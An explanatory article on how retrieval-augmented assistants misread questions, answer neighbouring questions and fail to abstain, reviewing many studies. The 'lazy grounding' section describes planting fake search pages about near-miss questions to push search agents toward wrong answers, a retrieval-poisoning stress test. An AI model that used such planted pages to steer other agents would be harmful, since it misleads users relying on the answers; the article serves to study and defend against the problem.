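# How language-model assistants show or hide confusion when they answer from retrieved documents

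## What can go wrong between a question and an answer drawn from documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents and a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. Developers use it when a model's parametric knowledge (what it can answer from training alone) is too old or too general, or when the answer is in private files such as contracts and hospital records. Assistants that search the web work the same way. Users can check the answers against the retrieved documents.

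Some of the mistakes RAG systems make are silent failures, meaning wrong answers with nothing in the reply to warn the user. A silent failure can occur when the assistant interprets the question in a way that the user did not intend or that the wording does not support, finds text that fits that interpretation, and answers fluently.

When an AI's answer expresses no doubt, people seem not to doubt it on their own. In one of five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 310 people were asked hard questions about films. Those without AI help withheld an answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult an AI, even though every AI reply on offer was wrong. None of the five experiments varied how much doubt the advice expressed, so it is unclear how much a warning would have helped.

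### From the question to the citation

"Who played Annie?" has at least three good answers. Aileen Quinn played the part in the 1982 film, Alicia Morton in the 1999 television film and Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 remake. The example comes from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), an experiment on ambiguous questions. A user who has just watched the 1999 version might type only those three words into an assistant.

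The system may first rewrite the question. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites a user's query as one or more targeted queries when it works with outside search providers, and it may add the user's approximate location or details from saved memories. For example, if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode may run several related searches for one question, a technique that Google's *AI features and your website* calls "query fan-out". Such additions are often what the user wanted, but they are guesses. For Annie, a rewriting model might add "2014" because the latest cinema film is a reasonable guess, and the system would then be working on a different question.

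Rewriting a query can help or harm the search, and how often it does either depends on the material. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) told a small model, Ministral 8B, to rewrite queries from three public test collections while preserving their intent. Search ranking quality fell by 9.0% on average for financial questions, rose by 5.1% for questions about Covid-19, and barely changed for scientific claims. The Covid-19 gain is uncertain because that collection had only 50 questions. One of the worst cases was "How does 'taking over payments' work?", a question about personal finance. The model rewrote it to refer to e-commerce platforms, and the relevant documents dropped out of the top ten results. In a subtler example from *Fishing for Answers* (2025), a user asked whether they could still recover housing-fund contributions three years after leaving a company, and the model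 searched for the time limits on withdrawals.

The next step is retrieval. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of a kind now common in industry. Software cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. A retriever returns the chunks closest to the query, and a second model reranks them. Both steps measure closeness to the query they receive. If that query is "Annie 2014 film cast", an article about the 2014 film is an excellent match and scores high even if the user meant a different film. Retrieval can also choose the film when the query hasn't been rewritten. The user's original question fits passages about all three films, and the passage with the most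 similar wording ranks first.

Only some of the passages a retriever finds are placed in the prompt as context, so evidence may not reach the model even when the search finds it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure, and uses retrieval failure for cases where the search never finds the right source. In a legal example from Leung and colleagues, the question was which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The system found the passage that gave one defendant's sentence as eight years, but the reranker placed it too low to be passed on. The model answered that the other defendant's four-year sentence was longer, while admitting that it had no figure to compare it with.

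Retrieving more passages doesn't always help. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that retrieving more passages made the context more likely to include the right one, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number and then declined. Several passages may also offer only one point of view. When Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, retrieved five passages for each of 499 questions people had asked Google, all five came from a single document in 37.3% of cases. If that document is the article on the 2014 *Annie*, the context may contain little to suggest another reading.

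The model then writes the answer. If its context covers only the 2014 film, "Quvenzhané Wallis played Annie" accurately reports the evidence. A misreading can also start at this step. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a RAG system's answers about the scientists' own papers. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model now well behind newer ones. When asked about "BVI noise", which in helicopter acoustics means blade vortex interaction, the system expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed the wrong kind of sound source. The explanation was coherent, and a reader from outside the field would have had little reason to doubt it.

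Finally, the citations can go wrong, though they are supposed to let the user catch such errors. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, which point to text that supports the sentence, from faithful ones, which point to text that the model actually used. Khan and Bhuyan tested faithfulness. They took four words from a model's answer, added them to a passage that the model had not cited for that claim, and ran the question again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at first named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the sentences tested on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web.

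Even a correct and faithful citation would not help the user who meant the 1999 film. OpenAI advises people to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, but the article on the 2014 film does support it. The retrieved article matched the query, the answer matched the article, and the citation matched the answer, but no step checked which film the user meant.

Search agents, which run several searches in sequence before answering, have more chances to go wrong. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), their follow-up queries stayed almost identical to the original question at first and began to drift at the third search. A system that missed the documents it needed rarely recovered in its final answer.

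### Four conditions that look alike from outside

A user who gets the wrong actress cannot tell what went wrong, and researchers often group quite different faults together. Four of these faults matter here.

| Condition | What it looks like with Annie | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The system misreads the question | The user asks about the 1999 film, a rewritten query loses the year, and the reply names Quvenzhané Wallis | Going back to the user's own words |
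| The question is ambiguous or faulty | "Who played Annie?" or "Why did Quvenzhané Wallis turn down the part of Annie?" | Asking which film, or giving all three names; correcting the false belief |
| The context lacks the answer | The user asks about the 1999 film, and the passages cover only 1982 and 2014 | Another search, or an admission that the documents do not settle it |
| The model misuses adequate context | The user asks about the 1999 film, all three cast lists are in the prompt, and the reply names Aileen Quinn | Better use of the passages already there |

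An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings with different answers. Often it is also underspecified, meaning it lacks a detail that would settle the answer, which here is the year. The question about Wallis turning down the part has a false premise because it assumes something untrue. Ambiguity and false premises are faults in the question, while misreading is an error by the system. The BVI question had only one sensible meaning in its setting, but the model still misread it. When a question is ambiguous, the same reply can be right for one user and a misreading for another.

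The conditions also cause one another. In the running example, an ambiguous question led the system to misread what the user meant, and the misreading led it to retrieve a context without the answer the user wanted. That context is sufficient, meaning that it holds enough information for a definite answer, when checked against the rewritten query, but insufficient when checked against the user's intention.

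Published error lists divide these failures differently. Leung and colleagues describe sixteen types of error, without claiming the list is complete, and sort them by the stage that caused them. Their first stage is splitting up the documents, so they have no separate category for a question misread before the search. Their "abstention failure" covers both ambiguous questions and answers missing from the documents. In their example, a user asks how much a company raised in December 2018, the passages contain no information about it, and the model replies that the company raised nothing. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) is closer to the division in the table. It separates misdirected searches, such as those built on the wrong entity or an unsupported assumption, from sound searches that miss the evidence and from faulty reasoning over sufficient evidence. It assigns each failure to the earliest component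 that made the result unrecoverable.

The labels matter because the problems have different remedies. A better retriever can supply a missing cast list, but it cannot retrieve which film the user was watching.

### Where confusion could show, and what "conceal" means

When something has gone wrong, or may have, signs of it could appear in three places. The first is the wording of the reply. The assistant might make its answer conditional, as in "If you mean the 2014 film, it was Quvenzhané Wallis", or state how certain it is in words or as a number, which researchers call verbal confidence. The second is the assistant's behaviour, such as asking which film the user means, declining to answer or running another search. The third is the model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect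 properties from these numbers, such as whether the question is ambiguous.

Users see an assistant's wording and whether it asks a question or refuses to answer. They may not see an extra search, and they never see activations. Here, "the assistant conceals its confusion" means that a sign of confusion exists somewhere but does not reach the user, and it does not imply intent. For example, Su and Cardie found that models often labelled a question ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet answered the same question directly when simply asked it. A pipeline can also lose the sign between components. If a rewriting model drafted one query for each of the three *Annie* films and the software passed on only the third, the model that wrote the answer would never receive the other two.

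Sometimes there may be no signal of confusion inside the model. Nobody examined Mixtral's activations while it explained boundary value problems, so we don't know whether they carried any trace of the other meaning. A developer could in principle make such a trace visible, but without one, the correction has to come from outside the model, most simply from the person who asked.

### Abstention, calibration and AUROC

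Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer cannot be determined. If the user asks about the 1999 film and the passages cover only the other two, "These documents do not name the lead of the 1999 film" is an abstention. Even models built on the same base can abstain at very different rates. When Khan and Bhuyan gave four such models the same prompt, which told them to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient, the models abstained on 15% to 52% of questions. Abstention lowers coverage, the share of questions that a system answers, so a low error rate means little unless coverage is also known.

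Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated assistant says "80% sure" a hundred times, about eighty of those answers are correct. People can be well or badly calibrated too. In another of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, with no money at stake, participants without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right. Participants with access to the faulty AI reported an average of 75.9 and got 10% right.

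AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score sorts cases into two groups. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. If an assistant gives three right answers confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.5, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

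For comparison, Kotte tried to predict which rewritten queries would make a search worse and reached an AUROC of 0.593 on the financial questions, even with information about the correct documents that a live system would not have. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence figure in the five-answer example leaves it at 0.83, although the assistant then claims to be only 45% sure of its best answer.

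## How does an assistant come to answer a different question from the one asked?

At the Academy Awards in February 2017, the presenters had the wrong envelope and announced *La La Land* as Best Picture, although *Moonlight* had won. A web page that answers "Which film did the presenters first announce as Best Picture?" with *La La Land* is accurate, and it also closely matches a search for which film officially won. If a user asks for the official winner and the assistant finds this page and replies "*La La Land*", it has answered the question about the announcement instead of the user's question.

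*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) uses a Best Picture question of this kind to introduce an experiment run at Duke University. In lazy grounding, a search agent finds factual evidence about a closely related question and gives that question's answer to the user. Here the user asks which film officially won, but the search returns a page about the film first announced as the winner, because the page shares the event, the award and most of the wording with the question. The page offers a film title, which is the type of answer the user wants, and the agent copies it without checking whether that film officially won. A filter for false or unreliable pages would not help, because nothing on the page is false.

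### Why the neighbouring page ranks high

Changing one condition in a passage barely affects its overall similarity to the query. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 to 60 days. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit, so a retriever that ignores dates cannot reliably select the one in force.

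Conditions that exclude something cause more trouble. If a traveller searches for a quiet hotel away from noisy nightlife, a review complaining about noisy nightlife repeats more of the traveller's words than one praising soundproofing and quiet back rooms. In *CoDeR*, Yin, Tang and Du (2026) built test sets around opposites, negations and exclusions, in which the suitable and unsuitable documents covered the same topic. Even the best existing method they compared placed an unsuitable document in the top two results for 74% of the queries with opposites, 73% of those with negations and 54% of those with exclusions. Adding a second scoring model, trained to judge whether a document meets the query's condition, lowered these figures to 53%, 49% and 48%. The tests were deliberately hard, and ordinary searches should do better.

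Retrievers can also rank a passage without the answer above one that contains it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight retrievers on 250 pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage contained the answer among unrelated sentences, and the other was a short decoy that repeated the subject's name but left out the answer. For a question about the publisher of the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the decoy included the title three times and mentioned mixed reviews. The retrievers selected the passage with the answer between 0.4% and 8.0% of the time. These were extreme cases, and some of the retrievers are now several years old.

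Another bias comes from the factual knowledge that most embedding models retain, to some degree, from the language models they are built on. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they named. The more strongly the underlying model associated an answer with the query, the more the retriever favoured the sentence containing it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The correlation was weaker, between 0.13 and 0.30, when the sentence with the expected answer stated a different relation from the one in the query. For "Who played Annie?", a retriever whose underlying model strongly associates the part with Aileen Quinn might favour passages that name her. The test sentences came from templates, so the size of the effect in ordinary documents is unknown. This bias would also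 be the same on every attempt, so repeating the question would not expose it.

### The lazy grounding experiment

A neighbouring page in the results does no harm if the model ignores it. To measure how often models fail to do so, Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each question so that the wording stayed close but the correct answer changed. One original question asked how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa published between 2000 and 2009 (three), and the rewrite asked about 2001 to 2009 (two). Other rewrites asked for a different attribute, narrowed the scope or swapped one related person for another. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 in a separate check to reject any rewrite that was ambiguous, lacked a supported answer or still fitted the original answer.

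The researchers then wrote ten fake search results, with accompanying web pages, for each question. Each result contained the rewritten question, or a paraphrase of it, and its answer. They did not publish the pages, to avoid contaminating the web. Instead, their software mixed the fake results with live Google results or, for BrowseComp+, with the benchmark's own document collection. An embedding model ranked everything by similarity to the agent's query, and the agent saw the top ten, so a planted page had to outrank real ones to appear.

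The same search agent ran on three models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. None was a leading model by the time the work appeared. Each model answered every original question three times with ordinary results and three times with the planted records in the pool.

Besides accuracy, the researchers measured rewrite-answer adoption. This is the share of runs with planted records added to the ordinary collection in which the agent's final answer was the answer to the rewritten question. On the Sosa question, "two" counts as adoption, while "five" would just be wrong. The measure therefore separates answering a substituted question from general confusion.

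In the table, each cell shows accuracy without and then with the planted records, followed by adoption in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| xbench (DeepSearch) | 69.3 → 52.0 (27.0) | 65.0 → 52.7 (23.0) | 74.3 → 71.0 (7.7) |
| GAIA | 66.0 → 57.3 (17.7) | 59.0 → 53.3 (22.0) | 62.3 → 57.0 (10.7) |
| BrowseComp+ | 27.0 → 19.3 (36.3) | 31.7 → 22.0 (29.0) | 43.0 → 52.3 (5.0) |
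| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.7 → 26.7 (17.7) | 30.7 → 24.3 (15.0) | 46.7 → 44.7 (13.7) |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average across the twelve pairs of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 17.3 points, for Tongyi on xbench. In six of the pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero. Every model adopted some neighbouring answers on every benchmark.

The rate at which agents adopt the neighbouring answer is often higher than the drop in accuracy, because many of the answers it replaced were already wrong. On xbench, Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer in 20.7% of cases where it had been right without the planted pages, and in 41.3% of cases where it had been wrong. An agent seems easier to mislead when it has found nothing better, although the pattern reversed in a few other pairs.

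Averaged over the four benchmarks, Gemini lost only 0.3 points, while Tongyi lost 8.9 and GPT-5 mini lost 8.5. Gemini and Tongyi had similar scores on xbench with ordinary search results, so a standard accuracy test would have been little help in predicting this difference. The researchers examined 100 runs from each of these two models. Planted snippets appeared in the search results in every run, but Tongyi opened at least one planted page in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. Differences in training or in the use of search tools could explain this, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

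Individual runs show where the check fails. One question asked how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. Tongyi answered 108, the figure for 2023, while Gemini used the right year and answered 123. Another question gave biographical clues about a former surgeon and asked for her name. Tongyi worked out that she was Casey Means but gave her brother's name, Calley Means, which the planted pages supplied. The agent's working included the correct name, but a user who saw only the reply would not have known that.

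Noticing a mismatch did not always lead to a correct answer. To answer a question about food additives, Tongyi needed a chemical's identification number in the PubChem database, but the planted pages gave its molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi noted that the figure was probably a molecular weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the identification number of the wrong chemical. This does not count as adoption because the final answer was not the planted one.

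On BrowseComp+, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% when the planted pages were present. One question asked for the hero of a game that a certain company had moved to an early console, and the planted pages included the game's name, *Venture*. Gemini had answered "Bounty Bob" without those pages, but used the game's name to reach the correct answer, "Winky", when they were present. A system that discarded every page about a related question would lose clues like this one.

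The researchers also tested Tongyi with the planted page in different positions and formats. Adoption was 9% when the page appeared early in a search, 10% in the middle and 15% near the end. Each condition had 100 runs, so the higher rate near the end reflects only a handful of questions. Format had a smaller effect. On 100 GAIA questions, adoption was 23% when the page gave the answer in a labelled field and 19% when it stated it in ordinary prose. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

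Repetition seems to have mattered more. Tongyi's accuracy was 49.5% when all ten planted records supported one neighbouring answer, and 73.0% when the ten records came from several different rewrites of the same question. It adopted a planted answer 20.2% of the time in the first case and 15.0% in the second.

None of these rates measures how often the error happens in ordinary use, because the researchers planted ten pages for every question and repeated the neighbouring answer in several places on each page. The agent saw only ten results at a time, so the planted pages may also have displaced genuine ones, and missing evidence may explain part of the drop. In a manual check of 40 rewritten questions, annotators found that the planted answer was wrong for the original question in all 40, as intended, but they could confirm that it was correct for the rewritten question in only 34. A few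 of the pages may therefore have been false as well as about a different question. The researchers scored only the final answers, so the results don't show how many of the wrong replies included a warning.

### A prompt that tells the agent to check

The obvious defence is to tell the agent to check that its answer fits the original question. Zhang and colleagues wrote a short instruction for the agent to keep the original question and its constraints fixed, and to identify exactly what each new piece of evidence supports before using it. Under this instruction, the agent may use evidence about a related question to guide further searching, but may give the answer to that question as its final answer only if it also satisfies the original question.

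On 100 xbench questions, the instruction reduced GPT-5 mini's adoption rate from 20.7% to 14.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 0.7 to 12.0 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to about twice the estimate. When no pages were planted, accuracy was about 64% with or without the instruction.

With the planted pages present, the instruction raised accuracy only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so the pages still lowered accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 12.0 without the instruction. The agent copied the neighbouring answer less often but usually still didn't find the right one. Some of those runs may have gone wrong the way Tongyi did with the molecular weight. The test covered one model and one benchmark, and a stronger model might follow the instruction better.

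Such a check cannot help when the query has no year to compare with the evidence, either because the user never gave one, as in "Who played Annie?", or because rewriting the query removed it.

Developers can also train models on near misses. *PrismRAG* (2025), a method for making models more resistant to distracting passages, includes a prompt for generating near misses by changing the names, dates or places in a real passage. For a question about a film's actors, one suggestion in the prompt is to alter the film's title slightly and change the actors' names.

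### The same error with nothing planted

Real web pages can mislead models in a similar way. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models with web search on questions whose answers change quickly. When a model failed, the researchers reran it with only the pages that contained the answer. If it then succeeded, they ran it again with those pages and the other pages it had originally retrieved. If it failed this time, they attributed the failure to distraction by the other pages.

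The two most accurate systems, which used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were weakest at using the pages they retrieved, mainly because some pages distracted them. Some of these pages were out of date, and others had the wrong scope. Hu and colleagues illustrate both problems with the record for Grammy wins for Album of the Year. Older pages name Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, tied with four wins each. A newer page names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists. The newer page is accurate but answers a narrower question, so an agent that always trusts the latest page would get this one wrong. To study such cases in a controlled way, the researchers changed a condition in a question, for instance from "worldwide" to "in the United States", and collected real pages that supported a different answer.

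These results still don't show how often models are misled in ordinary use, because the questions came partly from a set whose writers had revised each one until leading models consistently failed. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of the whole collection correctly. The results do show that pages nobody planted can mislead newer and stronger models than those in the Duke experiment.

*EchoSpec* (2026) tested search agents on collections in which several pages echoed the same claim. It found that the agents weighed evidence well once they had it, but that the echoing pages filled the top results and the agents stopped searching too soon. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of runs when one page echoed the claim, and in 20% to 31% when eight pages did.

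The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of clutter and different models. Repeated claims can keep the right page from reaching the model, and a page about a related question can mislead a model that already has the right page. Both effects may have occurred in the Duke experiment, which would help to explain why ten records that agreed on one answer did much more harm than ten that disagreed.

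### What scientists saw in answers about their own papers

All of this evidence comes from benchmark questions. In a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, scientists instead wrote questions about their own papers, so they knew exactly what each question meant. From the scientists' feedback on 68 answers, the researchers developed a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories. One category, question interpretation, has two patterns. In question misinterpretation, the system misunderstands part of the question and so answers incorrectly. In question redirection, it answers a related but different question.

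In an example of misinterpretation, a scientist asked how a team had reconciled the differences between real-world and simulated data, meaning how it had processed the two sets of data so that it could compare them. The system instead explained how to make the simulation more realistic. In an example of redirection, a scientist asked which sources were most influential, meaning the earlier work the author had relied on most, and the system discussed unspecified sources from other disciplines.

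Ten more scientists each wrote twelve questions and commented on the answers without seeing the list. Eight of them brought up misinterpreted questions. One had asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", which was a false premise because the system worked only in a crash. The model did not recognise that a crash cannot be nominal operation, and the scientist attributed this to missing background knowledge.

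Only one scientist mentioned redirection unprompted, and two identified it when they went through the answers again with a checklist. One had asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, components that bend light by diffraction, and got a description of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked." Another had asked for the results of an experiment and got an accurate statement of its design goals.

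The figures count scientists, not answers, so they don't give an error rate. Redirection may have come up less often because it is rarer or because it is harder to notice. Even scientists reading about their own paper can miss that a paragraph of true statements doesn't answer the question. The study also cannot show which component caused each error. Before its second search, the system added key phrases from its first results to the query, which could have shifted the search towards a related topic. A newer model than Mixtral 8x7B would probably misread fewer of these questions.

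The researchers accepted some unexpected readings of a question as reasonable. For example, one scientist asked how a paper's qualitative findings complemented or contradicted its quantitative results. The system described how the interviews added detail to the survey trends but did not compare the findings one by one.

### Questions garbled before the search

An assistant may receive different words from the ones the user intended, because speech recognition gets a name wrong or the user mistypes. The problem is common in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked for directions to Hunan Normal University but entered a similar-sounding wrong character. A language model that tried to correct the question replaced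 the university's name with that of a nonexistent institution.

Correction can also change the meaning of a question that was mostly right. Another user misspelled Rupert Murdoch's surname in Chinese and asked about the woman he married when he remarried. The model fixed the surname but changed the description of the woman to "ex-wife", so the corrected question reads naturally but asks about a different person.

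QuestionRAG is a system that corrects errors in users' questions. It first retrieves web page titles, past users' questions and encyclopedia entries that resemble the question in wording, meaning or pronunciation, then gives them to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured the character error rate, which is the number of character changes needed to reach the correct question, relative to its length. On about 1,000 questions from a commercial assistant's logs, most of them containing errors, the rate was 16.1% before correction. The model alone reduced it to 15.4%, and adding retrieved text reduced it to 12.5%. Further training with rewards for accurate corrections lowered it to 9.0%. The researchers scored only the corrected questions, not the answers to them, so the benefit to users is unknown.

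Retrieved text can also reinforce the mistake. One user asked "Who is Zhongnan Mountain?" but meant Zhong Nanshan, a doctor known for his work on SARS and Covid-19, whose name sounds the same. The retrieved web titles and past questions were about the mountain, and only one encyclopedia entry was about the doctor. The model without the extra training left the mountain in the question, while the trained version corrected it to the doctor's name.

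## Why do retrieved documents make a model answer when it should hold back?

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) calls context sufficient when it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. In its example, a user asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One retrieved passage explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page, perhaps because of a mistyped address. Another places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Both passages are highly relevant, but only the second is sufficient, because it names the laboratory.

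*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, Duke University and UC San Diego published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, defines context as sufficient if the information in it gives the question a plausible answer. "Plausible" only means that it could be an answer, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location. The answer doesn't have to be true, and raters can apply the label without knowing the true answer, so it can be used on live questions. Context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

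The definition allows a model to combine up to four linked facts but not to invent a link. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient context for a question about Bob's birthplace. The context becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

### Does the definition catch a misread question?

Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient for an ambiguous question only if it separates the possible readings and supplies an answer. For "What sport does Mia play?", a context that describes one Mia from New York who plays basketball and another from California who plays volleyball is sufficient, because it contains the answer whichever Mia the user means. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because Texas also has a Paris. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris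 to Marseille makes it sufficient.

The label describes what the context contains, so it cannot show which Mia the user meant. Similarly, a prompt with all three *Annie* cast lists is sufficient for "Who played Annie?", whichever film the user has in mind. If the prompt contains only the 2014 cast list, the definition strictly requires a rater to check whether the context settles which film the user means. A rater that sees one film and one name has little reason to check, and would probably label the context sufficient.

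The check can catch a misreading that the user's own words rule out, such as a rewritten query that drops the year "1999", but only if the developer runs it on the user's original query. The check should also reject the *La La Land* page for a question about the official winner of Best Picture.

To test how reliably models can judge whether a context is sufficient to answer a question, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. They made the set hard on purpose, and the insufficient contexts often mentioned the people or places in the question. They then had several automatic raters label the same pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human label for 107 of the 115 pairs (93.0%). They prompted it to list the questions it would need to answer first, including any about assumptions in the user's question. Without the worked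 example, its accuracy was 87.0%. FLAMe, a smaller model built for grading, reached 87.8%, and a simple search for the correct answer in the context reached 80.9%.

Gemini labelled an insufficient context as sufficient in about four of its eight errors. Joren and colleagues give no separate score for ambiguous questions, so the 93% is little evidence of how well Gemini handles cases like *Annie*.

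### How the models behaved

Joren and colleagues used Gemini as the rater, which let them sort many more answers. They took questions from three public sets. FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time, while many HotpotQA questions and all Musique questions require a model to combine facts. The rater judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique questions, even though that set comes with its own passages. The main models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B. All four date from mid-2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the rates below describe older models.

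Adding documents made the models more accurate overall, but it also made them abstain less often. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini's from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Many of the answers they gave instead of abstaining were wrong.

Rashtchian and Juan report the most dramatic figures for Gemma, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the study's charts give the rate without context for every question but the rate with insufficient context only for questions whose passages lacked the answer, and those may well be harder. They also do not name the question set.

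Joren and colleagues also found that when the context was insufficient, models, including the large ones, tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially if a question required several facts. In their hand-labelled cases, however, models abstained more often than they answered wrongly. The table gives the percentages for the 52 cases in which people had judged the context insufficient.

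| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0 | 40.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8 | 36.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1 | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8 | 34.6 | 9.6 |

Every model here abstained more often than it gave a wrong answer. Each case accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little. The questions also came from different sources. The reversal suggests that the balance between wrong answers and abstentions depends heavily on which questions a test contains, though it doesn't prove that the automatic labels were wrong. Silent failures were still common, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude giving wrong answers in more than a third of these cases.

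In the cases where human labellers judged the context sufficient, Claude was still wrong 3.2% of the time, GPT-4o 12.7%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 14.3% and Gemma 25.4%.

### Right answers from insufficient context

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the large models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly on the three public sets. On Musique, Gemini was right on 83.4% of questions with sufficient context and 49.5% of those without. Out of 100 questions, that makes about 37 right answers with sufficient context and 27 without, so abstaining on the second group would lose roughly two-fifths of Gemini's right answers. The loss would be far smaller on the hand-labelled set, where the models were right in only 8% to 23% of the insufficient cases.

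Joren and colleagues read through correct answers that models gave from incomplete context to see how the models reached them. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In others, the incomplete evidence was still useful. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context identified this as a video game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but it did not connect the game to the Mickey Mouse series, which a model can easily do itself.

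Another group consists of ambiguous questions for which the model guessed the intended interpretation. "Who is the spouse of a cast member from King of the Mountain?" could be about any married actor in the film, but the benchmark accepts only one answer. A model that happens to choose the same actor as the question's writer is marked correct, even though its response doesn't mention that the question was ambiguous.

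The study is less clear about how much of the 35–62% comes from knowledge the models already had. The main text describes this knowledge as only part of the explanation, and reports that models still gave many right answers after the researchers removed questions the models could answer without documents. A table caption attributes most of the effect to prior knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the main text. If the documents contributed nothing to those answers, a developer could get the same benefit by letting the model answer from memory and telling the user so.

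### Selective generation

Joren and colleagues first tried to train two small models to abstain. They took 2,000 training examples from each of two question sets and changed 400 of the answers to "I don't know". Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 53.6% of Musique questions before training but 37% to 39% afterwards, and its wrong answers rose from 26.8% to about 36%. Training on the correct answers alone lowered abstention further, to 31.4%. Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) call this "Not a good solution" in slides also titled *Sufficient Context*.

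Their alternative, selective generation, leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a small filter that either shows the user the model's answer or withholds it. The method works in four steps.

1. The system gets a confidence score from the answering model. For large commercial models, the prompt asks for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and the system keeps the more probable one. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge five times whether the answer was correct.
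2. FLAMe labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. It can read only 1,600 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so the system splits the context into chunks and accepts the whole context if any chunk is sufficient.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the two signals into one score. Researchers fit it beforehand on questions for which they know whether the answer was right.
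4. The system shows the answer if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. A higher threshold lowers coverage and should raise accuracy on the questions that remain.

In its standard form, the score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient))

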